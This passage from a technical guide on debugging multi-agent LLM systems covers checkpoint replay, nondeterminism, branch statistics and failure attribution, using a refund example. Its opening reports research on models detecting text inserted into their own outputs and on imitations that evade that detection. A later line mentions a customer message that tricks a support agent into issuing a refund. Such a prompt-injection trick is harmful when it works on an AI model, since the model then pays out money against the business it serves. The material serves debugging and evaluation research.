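
It is 0 when the model is certain and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely.

Five chat models each answered the same 20 prompts. Each model then read all five sets of answers as if they were its own replies, while the researchers measured its entropy at every token. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. This was true in both directions for each pair, so it can't be explained by one model writing more predictable text. The difference was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 at about 70 billion. A version of Llama without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant showed no difference.

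Surprise seems to be part of the explanation. A model's internal activity reflects how unexpected the latest token was. The researchers found that raising this signal in Llama-3.1-70B made the model less certain about the next token, and lowering it made the model more certain.

A second experiment is closer to editing an agent's plan. Given an open request such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", Llama tended to choose the same food each time, which suggests that it had settled on a topic before it began to write. When the researchers started its answer with "Haggis is", the rest of the answer had higher entropy than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis. The same happened with all eight topics. The two requests also differ in how open they are, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the version of Llama without the later training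 showed the opposite pattern.

When told to check, Llama could also report that someone had started its answer. In the five topics where short insertions reliably triggered this, it gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that the text was inserted. The researchers then replaced its stored representation of the open request with that of the specific one, which matched the inserted topic. The probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. This suggests that the model compares its answer with what it was going to say. The swap worked even after the answer was complete, so the model appears to make the comparison only when it has to give a verdict. The comparison also didn't depend on the surprise signal.

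Asvin G. and Lindsey used open models well behind the current leaders, with short prompts and no tools, and measured uncertainty about words rather than task outcomes. Nobody knows whether the effect is as strong in an agent's context, which is full of tool results and other people's text. Still, an agent that is less certain after an edit could produce more varied branches, regardless of the edit's content.

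### Drawing conclusions from an edited run

If an agent doesn't object to an edit, that is no evidence that the edit had no side effects. Asking the agent in the same branch whether it noticed the edit isn't a good check either. When Wang and colleagues warned models about possible insertions, the models detected and resisted more of them but also raised more false alarms. It is better to ask in a separate fork after the branch has finished.

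Editing what an agent receives is safer than editing what it has supposedly written. Requests, tool results and messages from other agents come from outside, so a changed one is not unusual. If testing a hypothesis requires changing an agent's own message, the developer can re-sample that step until the model writes something suitable. If it never does, they can write a replacement based on examples of the model's replies. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models had more trouble detecting imitations based on such examples.

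As a control, the developer can make a second edit that rewords the original message without changing its meaning. For the refund, that could be "Please find the order this customer placed and tell me what you find." If this branch also ends with a $48 refund, the request for labels may not be what changed the outcome.

The edit to step 2 avoids most of these problems for Records, which receives the new request as ordinary input. They may still affect the Coordinator if the developer has also changed its history, because it then continues from a request it didn't write. To check whether this matters, the developer can copy the labelled report from the edited branch and deliver it at step 4 of a branch where the Coordinator's original request is unchanged. If the customer still gets $48, the Coordinator can pay the right amount without the rewritten request in its history.

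## Re-sampling from a saved point and comparing the branches

Suppose the developer changes the request at step 2 to ask for labelled numbers, and the new branch refunds $48. Another run of the same edited branch might still refund $480. To find out whether the edit helps, the developer has to run the edited and unedited versions many times from the same checkpoint and count the results.

### Why the same context gives different continuations

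The random draw of each token causes most of the variation. Replies differ even at temperature zero, when the model always takes the most probable token, because of how servers do arithmetic.

Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In an extreme example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and their software groups these additions differently depending on the batch size. The same batch always gives the same result, but users can't control the batch size because it depends on how many other people are sending requests.

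These rounding differences are tiny and affect the reply only when two candidate tokens are almost tied. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors (GPUs) also affect replies, especially in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can change the chain of thought that follows.

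A difference this small can change an agent's outcome. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of a coding agent at temperature zero that began with the same 93 tokens. One continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". In the first run, the agent then searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole folder and solved the task. In their experiments, temperature zero delayed the first difference between runs (for one agent, the median moved from the 5th token to the 56th) but did not make success rates steadier.

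Lowering the temperature can also change how well an agent works. One agent's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero, while another's hardly changed. A developer who lowers the temperature so that branches vary less may therefore be debugging an agent that behaves differently from the one that failed.

### What deterministic inference costs

A server can avoid the rounding problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. With this switched on, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. Batch invariance also makes replies repeatable above temperature zero if each request includes a seed, a number that fixes the random draws.

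Making inference deterministic slows it down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program for running open models on a server. Both tests used a small model on one GPU. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models spread over four GPUs. The deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, took 1.59 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the normal modes. The paper's own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long, but someone has to tune it for each kind of traffic. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that applies determinism only to the requests that need it, which would suit a company that wants repeatable runs only for debugging.

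vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta feature that developers turn on by setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`. The tested models include versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. SGLang has a similar switch. Both belong to whoever runs the server, so a developer who uses a closed model through a provider's service can't turn them on.

Restarting from a checkpoint adds another rounding difference. Xin and colleagues explain that a server groups the additions differently when a model reads 150 tokens at once than when it reads 100 and writes the next 50. After a restore, the model reads all at once the text it originally wrote token by token. Without batch invariance, an unedited re-run could therefore differ from the original even on an idle server at temperature zero.

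With deterministic inference, a developer can replay a failure by re-running with the same seed. Measuring how often the failure happens requires different seeds, because twenty runs with one seed all give the same result.

### The unedited re-run as the control

Suppose the team pays the right refund 40% of the time without an edit, and the developer tries an edit that has no effect three times. The chance of at least one correct refund is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, so the edit would probably appear to work. Epperson and colleagues recommend running the same edit several times to separate a reliable fix from a lucky one. The developer also needs to know how often the team succeeds without the edit.

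Edited branches need to be compared with unedited re-runs from the same checkpoint rather than with the original run. The developer chose the original run because it failed, so almost anything they try next will look like an improvement. Unedited re-runs don't have this bias. They also go through the same saving and reloading as the edited branches, so any side effect of restoring, such as stray formatting tags, affects both groups.

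The edited and unedited runs should use the same model version, settings and simulated payment service. If a provider hosts the model, alternating between the two groups is better than finishing one first, because the service may change during the day.

### Twenty refunds with the edit and twenty without

The developer restores the checkpoint from just before Records reads the request. They run 20 branches with the vague request and 20 with the request for labels, and get these (invented) results:

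| | Wrong refunds | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| Edited | 3 of 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% |

The last column gives the Wilson interval, a range of plausible values for the true rate of wrong refunds. If p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of branches and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

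For 12 of 20, this is (0.696 ± 0.235) / 1.192, or 0.387 to 0.781. Over many experiments, about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate. The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works badly for small samples. If none of 20 branches paid the wrong amount, it would give exactly 0% to 0%, while Wilson's formula would give 0% to 16%.

The observed difference is 45 percentage points. Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives a range of about 15 to 66 points for the true difference. The edit very probably helps, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Three edited branches still paid the wrong amount, so the vague request isn't the only cause of wrong payments.

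Before running the first branch, the developer should decide what counts as each outcome. "Right amount", "wrong amount" and "no refund" need separate counts, because an edit that made the team give up without refunding anything would also reduce wrong refunds.

### How many branches to run

The number depends on how large an effect the developer wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the edit, each group needs about

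n = 7.85 · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

branches for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Wrong refunds without the edit | With the edit | Branches per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | 15 |
| 60% | 30% | 40 |
| 60% | 40% | 95 |
| 60% | 50% | 385 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number needed when groups are small, so 20 is a sensible number for a large effect. Smaller improvements take many more runs to detect. For a whole benchmark, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting an improvement of two percentage points typically takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting one point takes 36. Each run covers 500 problems, so even detecting a two-point improvement requires 4,500 attempts per agent.

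Testing many edits raises the chance of a false success. If ten edits are all useless and the developer tests each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is roughly 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of edits, which lowers it to 0.5% here. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the refund result about 0.8% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. That is convincing if the developer planned to test only this edit, but it narrowly misses the corrected threshold if the edit was the best of ten. A practical alternative is to try all ten on a few branches each, pick the most promising, and judge it only on a fresh set of edited and unedited runs.

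Branches cost less if they end early. The refund outcome is usually clear once Payments proposes a call, so the developer can end the branch before the confirmation to the customer. Cached prompts also save money, as they did with Shepherd, but the amount depends on where the edit is. A provider can reuse a prompt only up to the first changed token, so it can reuse nearly all of the prompt after an edit to the latest message but almost none after an edit at the start of the system prompt.

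### Using the same random numbers in both branches

Some edited branches do better than the unedited ones partly through chance in sampling, which makes the effect of the edit harder to measure. A developer who controls the sampler can reduce this problem by running the branches in pairs, one edited and one unedited, with the same random numbers in both. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) relates this method to common random numbers, an older technique for comparing simulations.

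Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with Gumbel-max sampling. For every possible token v with probability pᵥ, the software draws a random number uᵥ between 0 and 1 and converts it into noise gᵥ = −ln(−ln uᵥ). It then picks

token = argmaxᵥ (ln pᵥ + gᵥ)

which is the token with the highest total. Each token still wins with exactly its own probability, so this is ordinary sampling in another form. But the noise is now separate from the model's probabilities, and the software can use it again after an edit.

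For example, suppose Payments is about to write either "480" or "48", with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the noise is 0.3 and 0.5. Adding the noise to the log-probabilities gives −0.21 and −0.42, so "480" is chosen. If a trivial rewording changes the probabilities to 0.62 and 0.38, the same noise gives "480" again, but fresh noise might have given "48" by chance. If labelling the numbers changes the probabilities to 0.15 and 0.85, the totals become −1.60 and 0.34, and "48" is chosen. With the noise fixed, an edit can replace the chosen token only with one that it has made more likely relative to that token.

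Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, show how this saves runs. If X and Y are the scores of the two branches in a pair, then

Var(X − Y) with separate noise = Var(X − Y) with shared noise + 2 · Cov(X, Y)

where the covariance is for shared noise. Sharing therefore helps when the same noise tends to make both branches succeed or both fail. When they compared models on standard benchmarks, it reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75%. Those were single replies to single prompts, and long agent runs will probably save less.

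When the branches share noise, the developer should compare them pair by pair. Suppose the edit turned nine wrong refunds into right ones and no right ones into wrong ones. If the edit had no effect on accuracy, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and all nine would go the same way only 2 × 0.5⁹ = 0.4% of the time.

The method has several limits:

- The noise belongs to positions in the text. Once one branch has written an extra word, the same noise applies to different parts of the two sentences. Reusing the seed may not be enough either if a branch resumes partway through a reply, so Chatzi and colleagues save the random generator's state at every token.
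- Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens. The guarantee that a token loses only to one that has become relatively more likely may then fail.
- The same token can mean different things. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, give the example of a game in which option 2 means hiding from a bear in one scene and facing a lion in another. Shared noise favours option 2 both times, although a cautious player would choose differently.
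- Hosted models rarely give developers this control over sampling. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a way to infer suitable noise from finished text, but it requires the model's token probabilities, and more than one set of noise can fit the same text.

Tools and the outside world have randomness of their own. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) studied an agent that configures a mobile network. They predicted the network's speed after a changed request by reusing the model's noise and estimating the network's hidden conditions from the original run. Their average error was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for running everything again. However, the "real" network was also a simulation, built with the same software as the model used to predict its behaviour. For the refund, it is much simpler to use a simulated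 payment service that always gives the same response to the same call.

### Finding where two branches part

A developer with forty finished branches should sort them by outcome before reading any text. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) ran each of 739 questions ten times through an Adobe system that answers questions about product documentation. Pairs of answers to the same question averaged 0.90 on BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, but only 0.49 on BLEU, which measures overlap in wording. Comparing the wording alone would have suggested many changes that made no difference to the answer.

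The next step is to find where a successful branch and a failed one first differ. Bjarnason and colleagues define this as the first position k at which the tokens differ, min{k : tₖ ≠ t′ₖ}. This position is easy to compute but gives a developer little information, since the median for one agent was the fifth token. The first difference in what the agents do is usually more informative.

Gupta and colleagues looked for this kind of difference. They used a language model to exclude pairs of runs whose answers had the same meaning. For the other 8,092 pairs, about a quarter of the total, they aligned the two traces and found the first step at which the runs acted differently. The first difference was a search in 43.9% of these pairs, and in 20.1% it was specifically the number of searches the agent launched at once in its first round. In 18.0%, the runs took matching steps and only the final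 answers differed. These percentages depend on how much two searches had to differ to count as different, and the researchers tried only one threshold.

Aligning steps by number fails as soon as one branch has an extra step. It is better to match them by agent, type of step and tool, and leave gaps where a step has no counterpart. Here are two of the unedited refund branches:

| Step | Branch that pays $480 | Branch that pays $48 |
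|---|---|---|
| Records looks up the order | `find_order` | `find_order` |
| Records reports | "480" | "It's 480." |
| Coordinator asks what the number means | – | Records replies "order number; the amount is $48" |
| Coordinator instructs Payments | "Refund 480" | "Refund $48" |
| Payments proposes | `refund(480)` | `refund(48)` |

The branches first differ in the wording of the report, but the first difference in action is the Coordinator's question. This suggests testing another edit that tells the Coordinator to ask about unlabelled numbers. The table can't show that the question caused the right refund, because the slightly different report may have prompted the question.

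### Tools for viewing and running branches

AGDebugger's overview shows each session as a column. Epperson and colleagues mark the start of a new session with a horizontal dash and fade the messages it shares with the previous one. Clicking a block opens the full message. This works well for comparing a few edits, but forty branches would need forty columns, and a table of outcomes would be easier to read.

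LangGraph keeps all the branches of a thread in one history. According to LangChain, the history in its web interface loads only ten checkpoints by default, and neighbouring entries can belong to different branches, so developers have to follow each checkpoint's `parent_checkpoint` field to trace one branch. A checkpoint's `tasks` field is also easy to misread because it lists the steps that will run next, not the ones that produced the checkpoint. LangChain suggests showing the conversation on the left and a timeline of checkpoints on the right, along with a view of what changed between consecutive checkpoints.

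METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built Vivaria to run agents on test tasks and inspect the results. Users can view every model request and response, and tag and comment on important points in a run. METR's *Glossary* explains that Vivaria can start several branches of an agent in one container (an isolated environment with its own files), each with different settings or prompts. The branches share files, so one can affect another. METR therefore uses branching only to explore how agents behave, and gives each agent its own container in formal evaluations. METR's *Vivaria* now recommends Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, for new projects.

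AgentLens, a tool for studying coding agents, gives each branch its own copy of the files. AgentLens' *Resampling & Replay* describes four ways to re-run an agent:

| Method | What runs again | Do tools run? | Separate files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn resample | One model call, unchanged | No | Not needed |
| Intervention | One model call, with edited input | No | Not needed |
| Session resample | A whole session | Yes | Yes |
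| Turn replay | Everything from a chosen turn onwards | Yes | Yes |

Developers can use the two single-call methods to study one decision with little compute. For example, a developer could use an intervention to change a tool's result, part of the system prompt or the model's earlier reasoning, and then collect ten new replies. Both methods require the exact requests from the original run, so the developer has to turn on request capture before that run.

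Turn replay is closer to the refund experiment and, despite its name, is mostly re-sampling. AgentLens restores the conversation up to the chosen turn, supplies the recorded tool results, and lets the agent continue live. Each branch works in a git worktree, a separate folder linked to the same version history, so several can run at once without overwriting each other's files. AgentLens restores the files from the latest snapshot at or before the chosen turn, and it takes snapshots only when it detects that the agent has written to a file. Any test database still needs a separate copy for each branch.

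## Finding the step that caused a failure

So far the developer has guessed that the report at step 4 or the request at step 2 caused the failure. Guessing is easy in a run of eight steps, but a run of 50 to 100 messages needs a more systematic search. The developer can read the log, have a model read it, or change steps one at a time and count the outcomes.

### Reading the log

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues turned log reading into a benchmark called Who&When. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, with labels for the responsible agent and the step of the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it, and nothing else, would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the label goes to the earliest:

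t* = min{t : correcting only step t leads to success}

In the refund run, a clear report at step 4, a correct instruction at step 5 or a correct call at step 6 would each have led to a $48 refund. The decisive error is at step 4 because it is the earliest of the three. An annotator who counts the vague request at step 2 as an error might choose step 2 instead.

Agent accuracy is the share of failed runs for which a method names the labelled agent, and step accuracy is the share for which it names the labelled step. Some benchmarks, such as the one in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), also report how often a guess falls within a few steps of the label. In the original Who&When study, the best results were 53.5% agent accuracy and 14.2% step accuracy, and some methods did worse than random guessing. The study tested models including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, so these are early figures.

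Later methods are more accurate, though the earlier accuracy was low. *AgenTracer* describes a small model, trained on failures with known causes, that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%. In *AgentDebugX*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues have a model read the whole run, investigate suspicious parts over several turns and then cross-examine its own diagnosis. With a 9-billion-parameter open model, this method identified both the right agent and the right step in 28.8% of cases, against 21.7% for the best method that reads the log once. A larger model might well do better.

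Zhu and colleagues also fed the diagnoses back to an agent that had failed 73 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The agent solved 13 in one re-run, compared with 4 to 6 for three other self-correction methods. The gain is useful, but it doesn't prove that the diagnoses were correct, because a hint can help an agent even if it points to the wrong step.

If you have many runs of the same task, you can compare their logs instead of studying just one. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes FAMAS, which ranks agents by how their activity differs between successful and failed runs. Comparing the refund branches this way would highlight a bare "480" from Records, but also anything else that tends to accompany failure.

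### Problems with the labels

Low scores may be partly due to the benchmarks. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have several plausible explanations, and that earlier benchmarks understated models' performance by accepting only one. Ma and colleagues found the same ambiguity when they re-annotated part of Who&When for *DoVer*.

High scores can also be misleading. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites research by Naagarajan and Streif in which always naming the last step as the cause was right 67–96% of the time on existing test suites. This method's accuracy dropped to near chance only on failures whose decisive step could be confirmed by replay.

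One remedy is to plant the error. *Who&When Pro* replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen step, introduced a single error there and kept the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known faulty step. However, planted errors may differ from the ones agents make on their own, and a natural failure can involve more than one mistake.

A deeper problem is that a log contains only what happened. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading a finished transcript can't show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. The paper cites MAST, a list of 14 failure types drawn from 150 traces. MAST's creators found that failures to verify results were also frequent in successful runs. In the refund run, nobody compared the refund with the charge. If nobody does so in the shop's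 correct refunds either, the missing check doesn't explain why this one went wrong.

Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank the evidence by strength. Signs of progress, such as a completed subgoal, are the weakest. Tracing where information went is stronger, and changing a step and re-running is the strongest. Following "480" from the lookup to the payment is the second kind of evidence.

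### Testing a diagnosis by replay

Some methods combine reading a run with re-running it. In *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model names a suspect step, writes a patch for it, replays the run with the patch and uses the result to revise its diagnosis. On four benchmarks, this located errors more accurately than other methods using the same model, with the largest gains on runs built around structured tool calls.

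Canale and Soulis go further and score diagnoses without any labels. In their benchmark, a model reads a failed run, picks one step and writes a replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue, five times over. It also makes five unedited re-runs with the agent's original action. If Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, a is the original action and a′ the replacement, the score is

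repair = mean of Y with a′ − mean of Y with a

The tasks come from a simulated online shop, where agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. Canale and Soulis used 62 failures that recurred when the agent tried again. The failed runs averaged 66 steps.

The highest-scoring of 13 recent models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. No difference between any two models was significant after correction for multiple tests, so the ranking means little. Of the 62 failures, 5 were not repaired by any model. When the researchers made a strong model change the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points, so always blaming the last step doesn't work here.

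These scores are far more encouraging than 14.2%, but they measure whether a change fixes the run. Canale and Soulis note that such a change need not be at the earliest cause. In the refund run, replacing refund(480) with refund(48) at step 6 would get full marks, although the mistake was at step 4. The failing agents were also deliberately small models, and a stronger model may be able to work out the right action by itself.

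### Causal Agent Replay

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, presents a method (CAR for short) that needs no diagnosis to start from. It treats the run as a causal model, in which each variable depends on earlier ones and a researcher can change one variable to see what follows. The run is written as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

At step k, the agent has a state sₖ, which includes its instructions and message history. The model draws an action aₖ at random, with probabilities that depend on sₖ, and the environment returns a result oₖ. At the end, a scoring function rates the outcome y between 0 and 1.

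CAR has five operations, each of which changes one thing and has the agent decide everything afterwards again:

| Operation | What changes at step k | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| `do_resample` | The model draws its action again, with nothing edited | Records writes a new report |
| `do_action` | The developer sets the action | Records reports "order 480, amount $48" |
| `do_observation` | The developer replaces a tool's result | The lookup returns a different order number |
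| `do_context` | The developer edits the history | The request to Records asks for labels |
| `do_policy` | Another model takes over from this step | A stronger model writes the report and everything after it |

Attribution relies on `do_resample`. For each step k, the software keeps the earlier steps as recorded, re-draws step k and runs forward many times. For a run that failed, the effect of the step is

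effectₖ = 1 − P(failure | re-draw step k)

Suppose the developer does this for the refund, with 20 runs per step. Re-drawing any of steps 1 to 4 gives a wrong refund in 12 of the 20 runs, an effect of 40 percentage points. Re-drawing step 5 or 6 gives a wrong refund in all 20 runs, an effect of zero.

Steps 1 to 3 appear as responsible for the failure as step 4 because running forward from an early step also re-samples every later one. The Coordinator may write exactly the same plan at step 1, but Records then writes a new report at step 4, and in 8 of the 20 runs that report is clear enough. The plan then appears to have caused an improvement that came from the new report.

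Shah deals with this by picking the latest step with a clear effect, meaning one whose confidence interval excludes zero. CAR calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing 20 results at random from the 20 observed ones, allowing repeats, and measuring how much the effect varies. For steps 1 to 4, a simple version of this gives a range of about 20 to 60 points. Trying again at step 5 or 6 doesn't save the run, because Records has already sent the bare "480". The rule therefore picks step 4, which is the right answer here.

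### Where the latest-step rule misleads

The latest-step rule finds the last point at which another attempt could have saved the run, which can come well after the original mistake. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,794 runs by command-line agents, distinguishes between when a failure begins, when it locks in and when it becomes observable. The rule finds something close to the lock-in point, as does AgentRx, a log-reading tool in Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* that is designed to find the moment a run becomes unrecoverable.

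For example, suppose that in half of the runs where the Coordinator gets a second try, it asks what "480" means. About 10 of 20 re-draws of step 5 would then end in a wrong refund, and the rule would attribute the failure to the Coordinator. This is useful because a more careful Coordinator would catch the mistake, but Records still made it. Adding an unreliable safeguard late in a run can shift the blame from the agent that made the mistake to the safeguard.

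The answer also depends on the number of runs per step. If the Coordinator questions a bare number only one time in ten, re-drawing step 5 saves about 2 runs in 20. A simple bootstrap interval excludes zero only if at least 4 of the 20 runs are saved, so the rule would probably still pick step 4. With 200 runs per step and the same agent behavior, about 20 would be saved, the effect would be clear, and the rule would pick step 5.

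It is safer to look at all the steps and find where the failure rate jumps. In this version of the example, the results with plenty of runs might be:

| First step re-drawn | Steps kept as recorded | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 to 3 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 to 4 | 90% |
| 6 | 1 to 5 | 100% |

Keeping the recorded report at step 4 raises the failure rate by 30 percentage points, and keeping the instruction at step 5 as well raises it by 10 more. Most of the bad luck therefore came from Records, and some from the Coordinator. But a difference between two estimates is less certain than either estimate. With only 20 runs per step, the 30-point increase has a margin of error of about 25 points.

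Re-drawing also can't expose a mistake that the agent makes every time. If Records always answers a vague request with a bare number, a new report at step 4 will be just as bad as the old one, so the step's effect will be zero. The rule might then pick step 2, where the Coordinator sometimes happens to write a better request, or find no step at all. The remedy is to replace the action instead of re-drawing it. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) do this with CausalFlow, which looks for the smallest edit to a step that turns the failure into a success. However, according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, CausalFlow predicts the result of an edit when it can't re-run the later steps.

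It is uncertain how often runs have a clear turning point. *Before the Fall* tested small local agents on calendar, refund, email and stock tasks, and looked for the shortest opening part of each recorded run from which a new continuation would still fail. Of 25 natural failures, 13 had such a point partway through the run, 5 failed even from the start, and 7 gave unstable results. The researchers also disturbed the agents' evidence, memory or tool arguments, and only 7 of the 50 failures they kept from this test had a clear turning point. The models were older, so the proportions may be different now, but a tool that always names a step will sometimes name one that was not a turning point.

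### When a failure takes two mistakes

Suppose the shop adds an Audit agent that should compare every refund with the original charge before any money is sent. A refund now goes wrong only if Records leaves out the amount and Audit skips the comparison, as happened in the failed run. Each mistake happens with probability 0.3 when its step is re-sampled, independently of the other.

The developer can keep either of these steps as recorded and re-draw the other, which gives four cases:

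| Kept as recorded | Probability of a wrong refund |
|---|---|
| Neither step | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Only the Records mistake | 0.3 |
| Only the Audit mistake | 0.3 |
| Both mistakes | 1 |

Re-drawing either step while keeping the other lowers the probability from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.4, but re-drawing both steps lowers the probability by only 0.91. Running forward from each step makes the double counting worse, because re-drawing the report also re-draws Audit's check, which gives Records alone an effect of 0.91. The latest-step rule would select only Audit.

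The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players, avoids this. It starts with nothing kept as recorded, adds the recorded steps back one at a time, and measures how much each raises the probability of failure. Because the order matters, it averages over all orders. If Records comes first, its mistake raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.3. If it comes second, the increase is from 0.3 to 1. Its share is therefore

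φ = ½ · (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ · (1 − 0.3) = 0.105 + 0.35 = 0.455

Audit gets the same share by symmetry, and the two add up to exactly 0.91.

A wrong refund requires both agents' mistakes, so completely repairing either agent would prevent all such failures. Records' share of 0.455 therefore doesn't mean that repairing it would prevent 45.5% of them. The developer should choose whichever repair is easier and more reliable, but the Shapley values don't measure ease or reliability.

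Eight steps have 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and each additional step doubles the number, so CAR samples random orders. It pairs each order with its reverse and stops when it reaches a budget. Even one order of eight steps involves nine probabilities, so estimating each with 20 runs takes 180 runs. CAR makes a new estimate of a probability each time it comes up, because reusing stored estimates would make the results look more certain than they are.

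Some combinations also make little sense as a conversation. To calculate the shares in the original refund run, the software would have to re-draw the report at step 4 while keeping the instruction at step 5. The Coordinator could then receive "order 480, amount $48" and still tell Payments to refund 480. That instruction would be off-policy text, which makes the result hard to trust. The Audit example avoids this problem only because Audit can skip its comparison whatever the report contains.

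### How well CAR has been tested

Shah validated CAR only on small simulated processes with a planted cause. In one, with three steps, the latest-step rule correctly picked the middle step. Another had the same structure as the Audit example, plus a third step that didn't matter. CAR estimated the shares as 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. Their sum was 0.909, and the true value was 0.91.

These tests would have caught an error in the method's arithmetic, but they don't show how often CAR finds the right step in a real agent's run, where steps depend on one another and nobody knows the true cause. In Shah's demonstration, a customer's message tricks a support agent into issuing a refund. The demonstration uses simulated tools, and CAR doesn't cover real tools with side effects. Shah advises scoring outcomes with fixed rules where possible, because a model acting as judge adds its own errors. For the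 refund, the rule is that the amount paid must equal the charge.

CAR also depends on correctly restoring the state before each step. Shah recommends measuring how often a replayed agent repeats its recorded actions, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the paper gives no figure for this. They also found no measured check of this kind in REFLECT, *DoVer*, CausalFlow or *Who&When Pro*.

Their own experiment shows that comparing restored copies with one another can miss an error in the restoration. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, and restored five identical copies of each. A fixed program chose the actions, so no model added randomness. The five copies always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the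 position in the random number sequence that decided which calls would fail. Once the researchers saved and restored that too, every copy matched the original. The final outcome was the same in all cases, so checking only the outcome would also have missed the problem.

A developer should check a restore by comparing it with the original run, since comparing restored copies with one another isn't enough. A hosted model's replies vary even after a perfect restore, so the developer has to compare how often each outcome occurs.

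### Deleting one document at a time

A similar method can show which of the documents an agent read affected its run. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) studied an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. They used 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions usually require facts from more than one article. They removed each document the agent read from the search results in turn, kept the earlier steps as recorded and let the agent continue, which produced 23,322 comparisons.

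The researchers scored each deletion by whether the final answer got worse, whether the next search found less relevant material and whether the agent needed more searches. They then compared this score with a common measure of a document's usefulness, which is how much it helps a model that receives only the question and that document. The two were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026 on a scale from −1 to 1. About 35.7% of the documents didn't help the separate model, but removing them made the agent's run worse. The researchers call these bridge documents.

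In one case, the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. It found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The passage gave the agent a name to search for, but someone reading the log for relevant documents could easily skip it because it doesn't answer the question. Across the study, names that distinguished relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names that appeared only in irrelevant documents. This fits the explanation, but the researchers couldn't establish that the useful names came mainly from bridge documents.

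The 35.7% is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 3.3% of the documents helped the separate model, so nearly every document whose removal hurt the agent counted as a bridge. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that the expected figure would be 35.6% even if the two measures were completely unrelated. When they used search-engine scores instead of the separate model, bridge documents made up 27.2% of the cases where two such scores agreed, and the correlation was still close to zero. They tested only one agent, built on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024.

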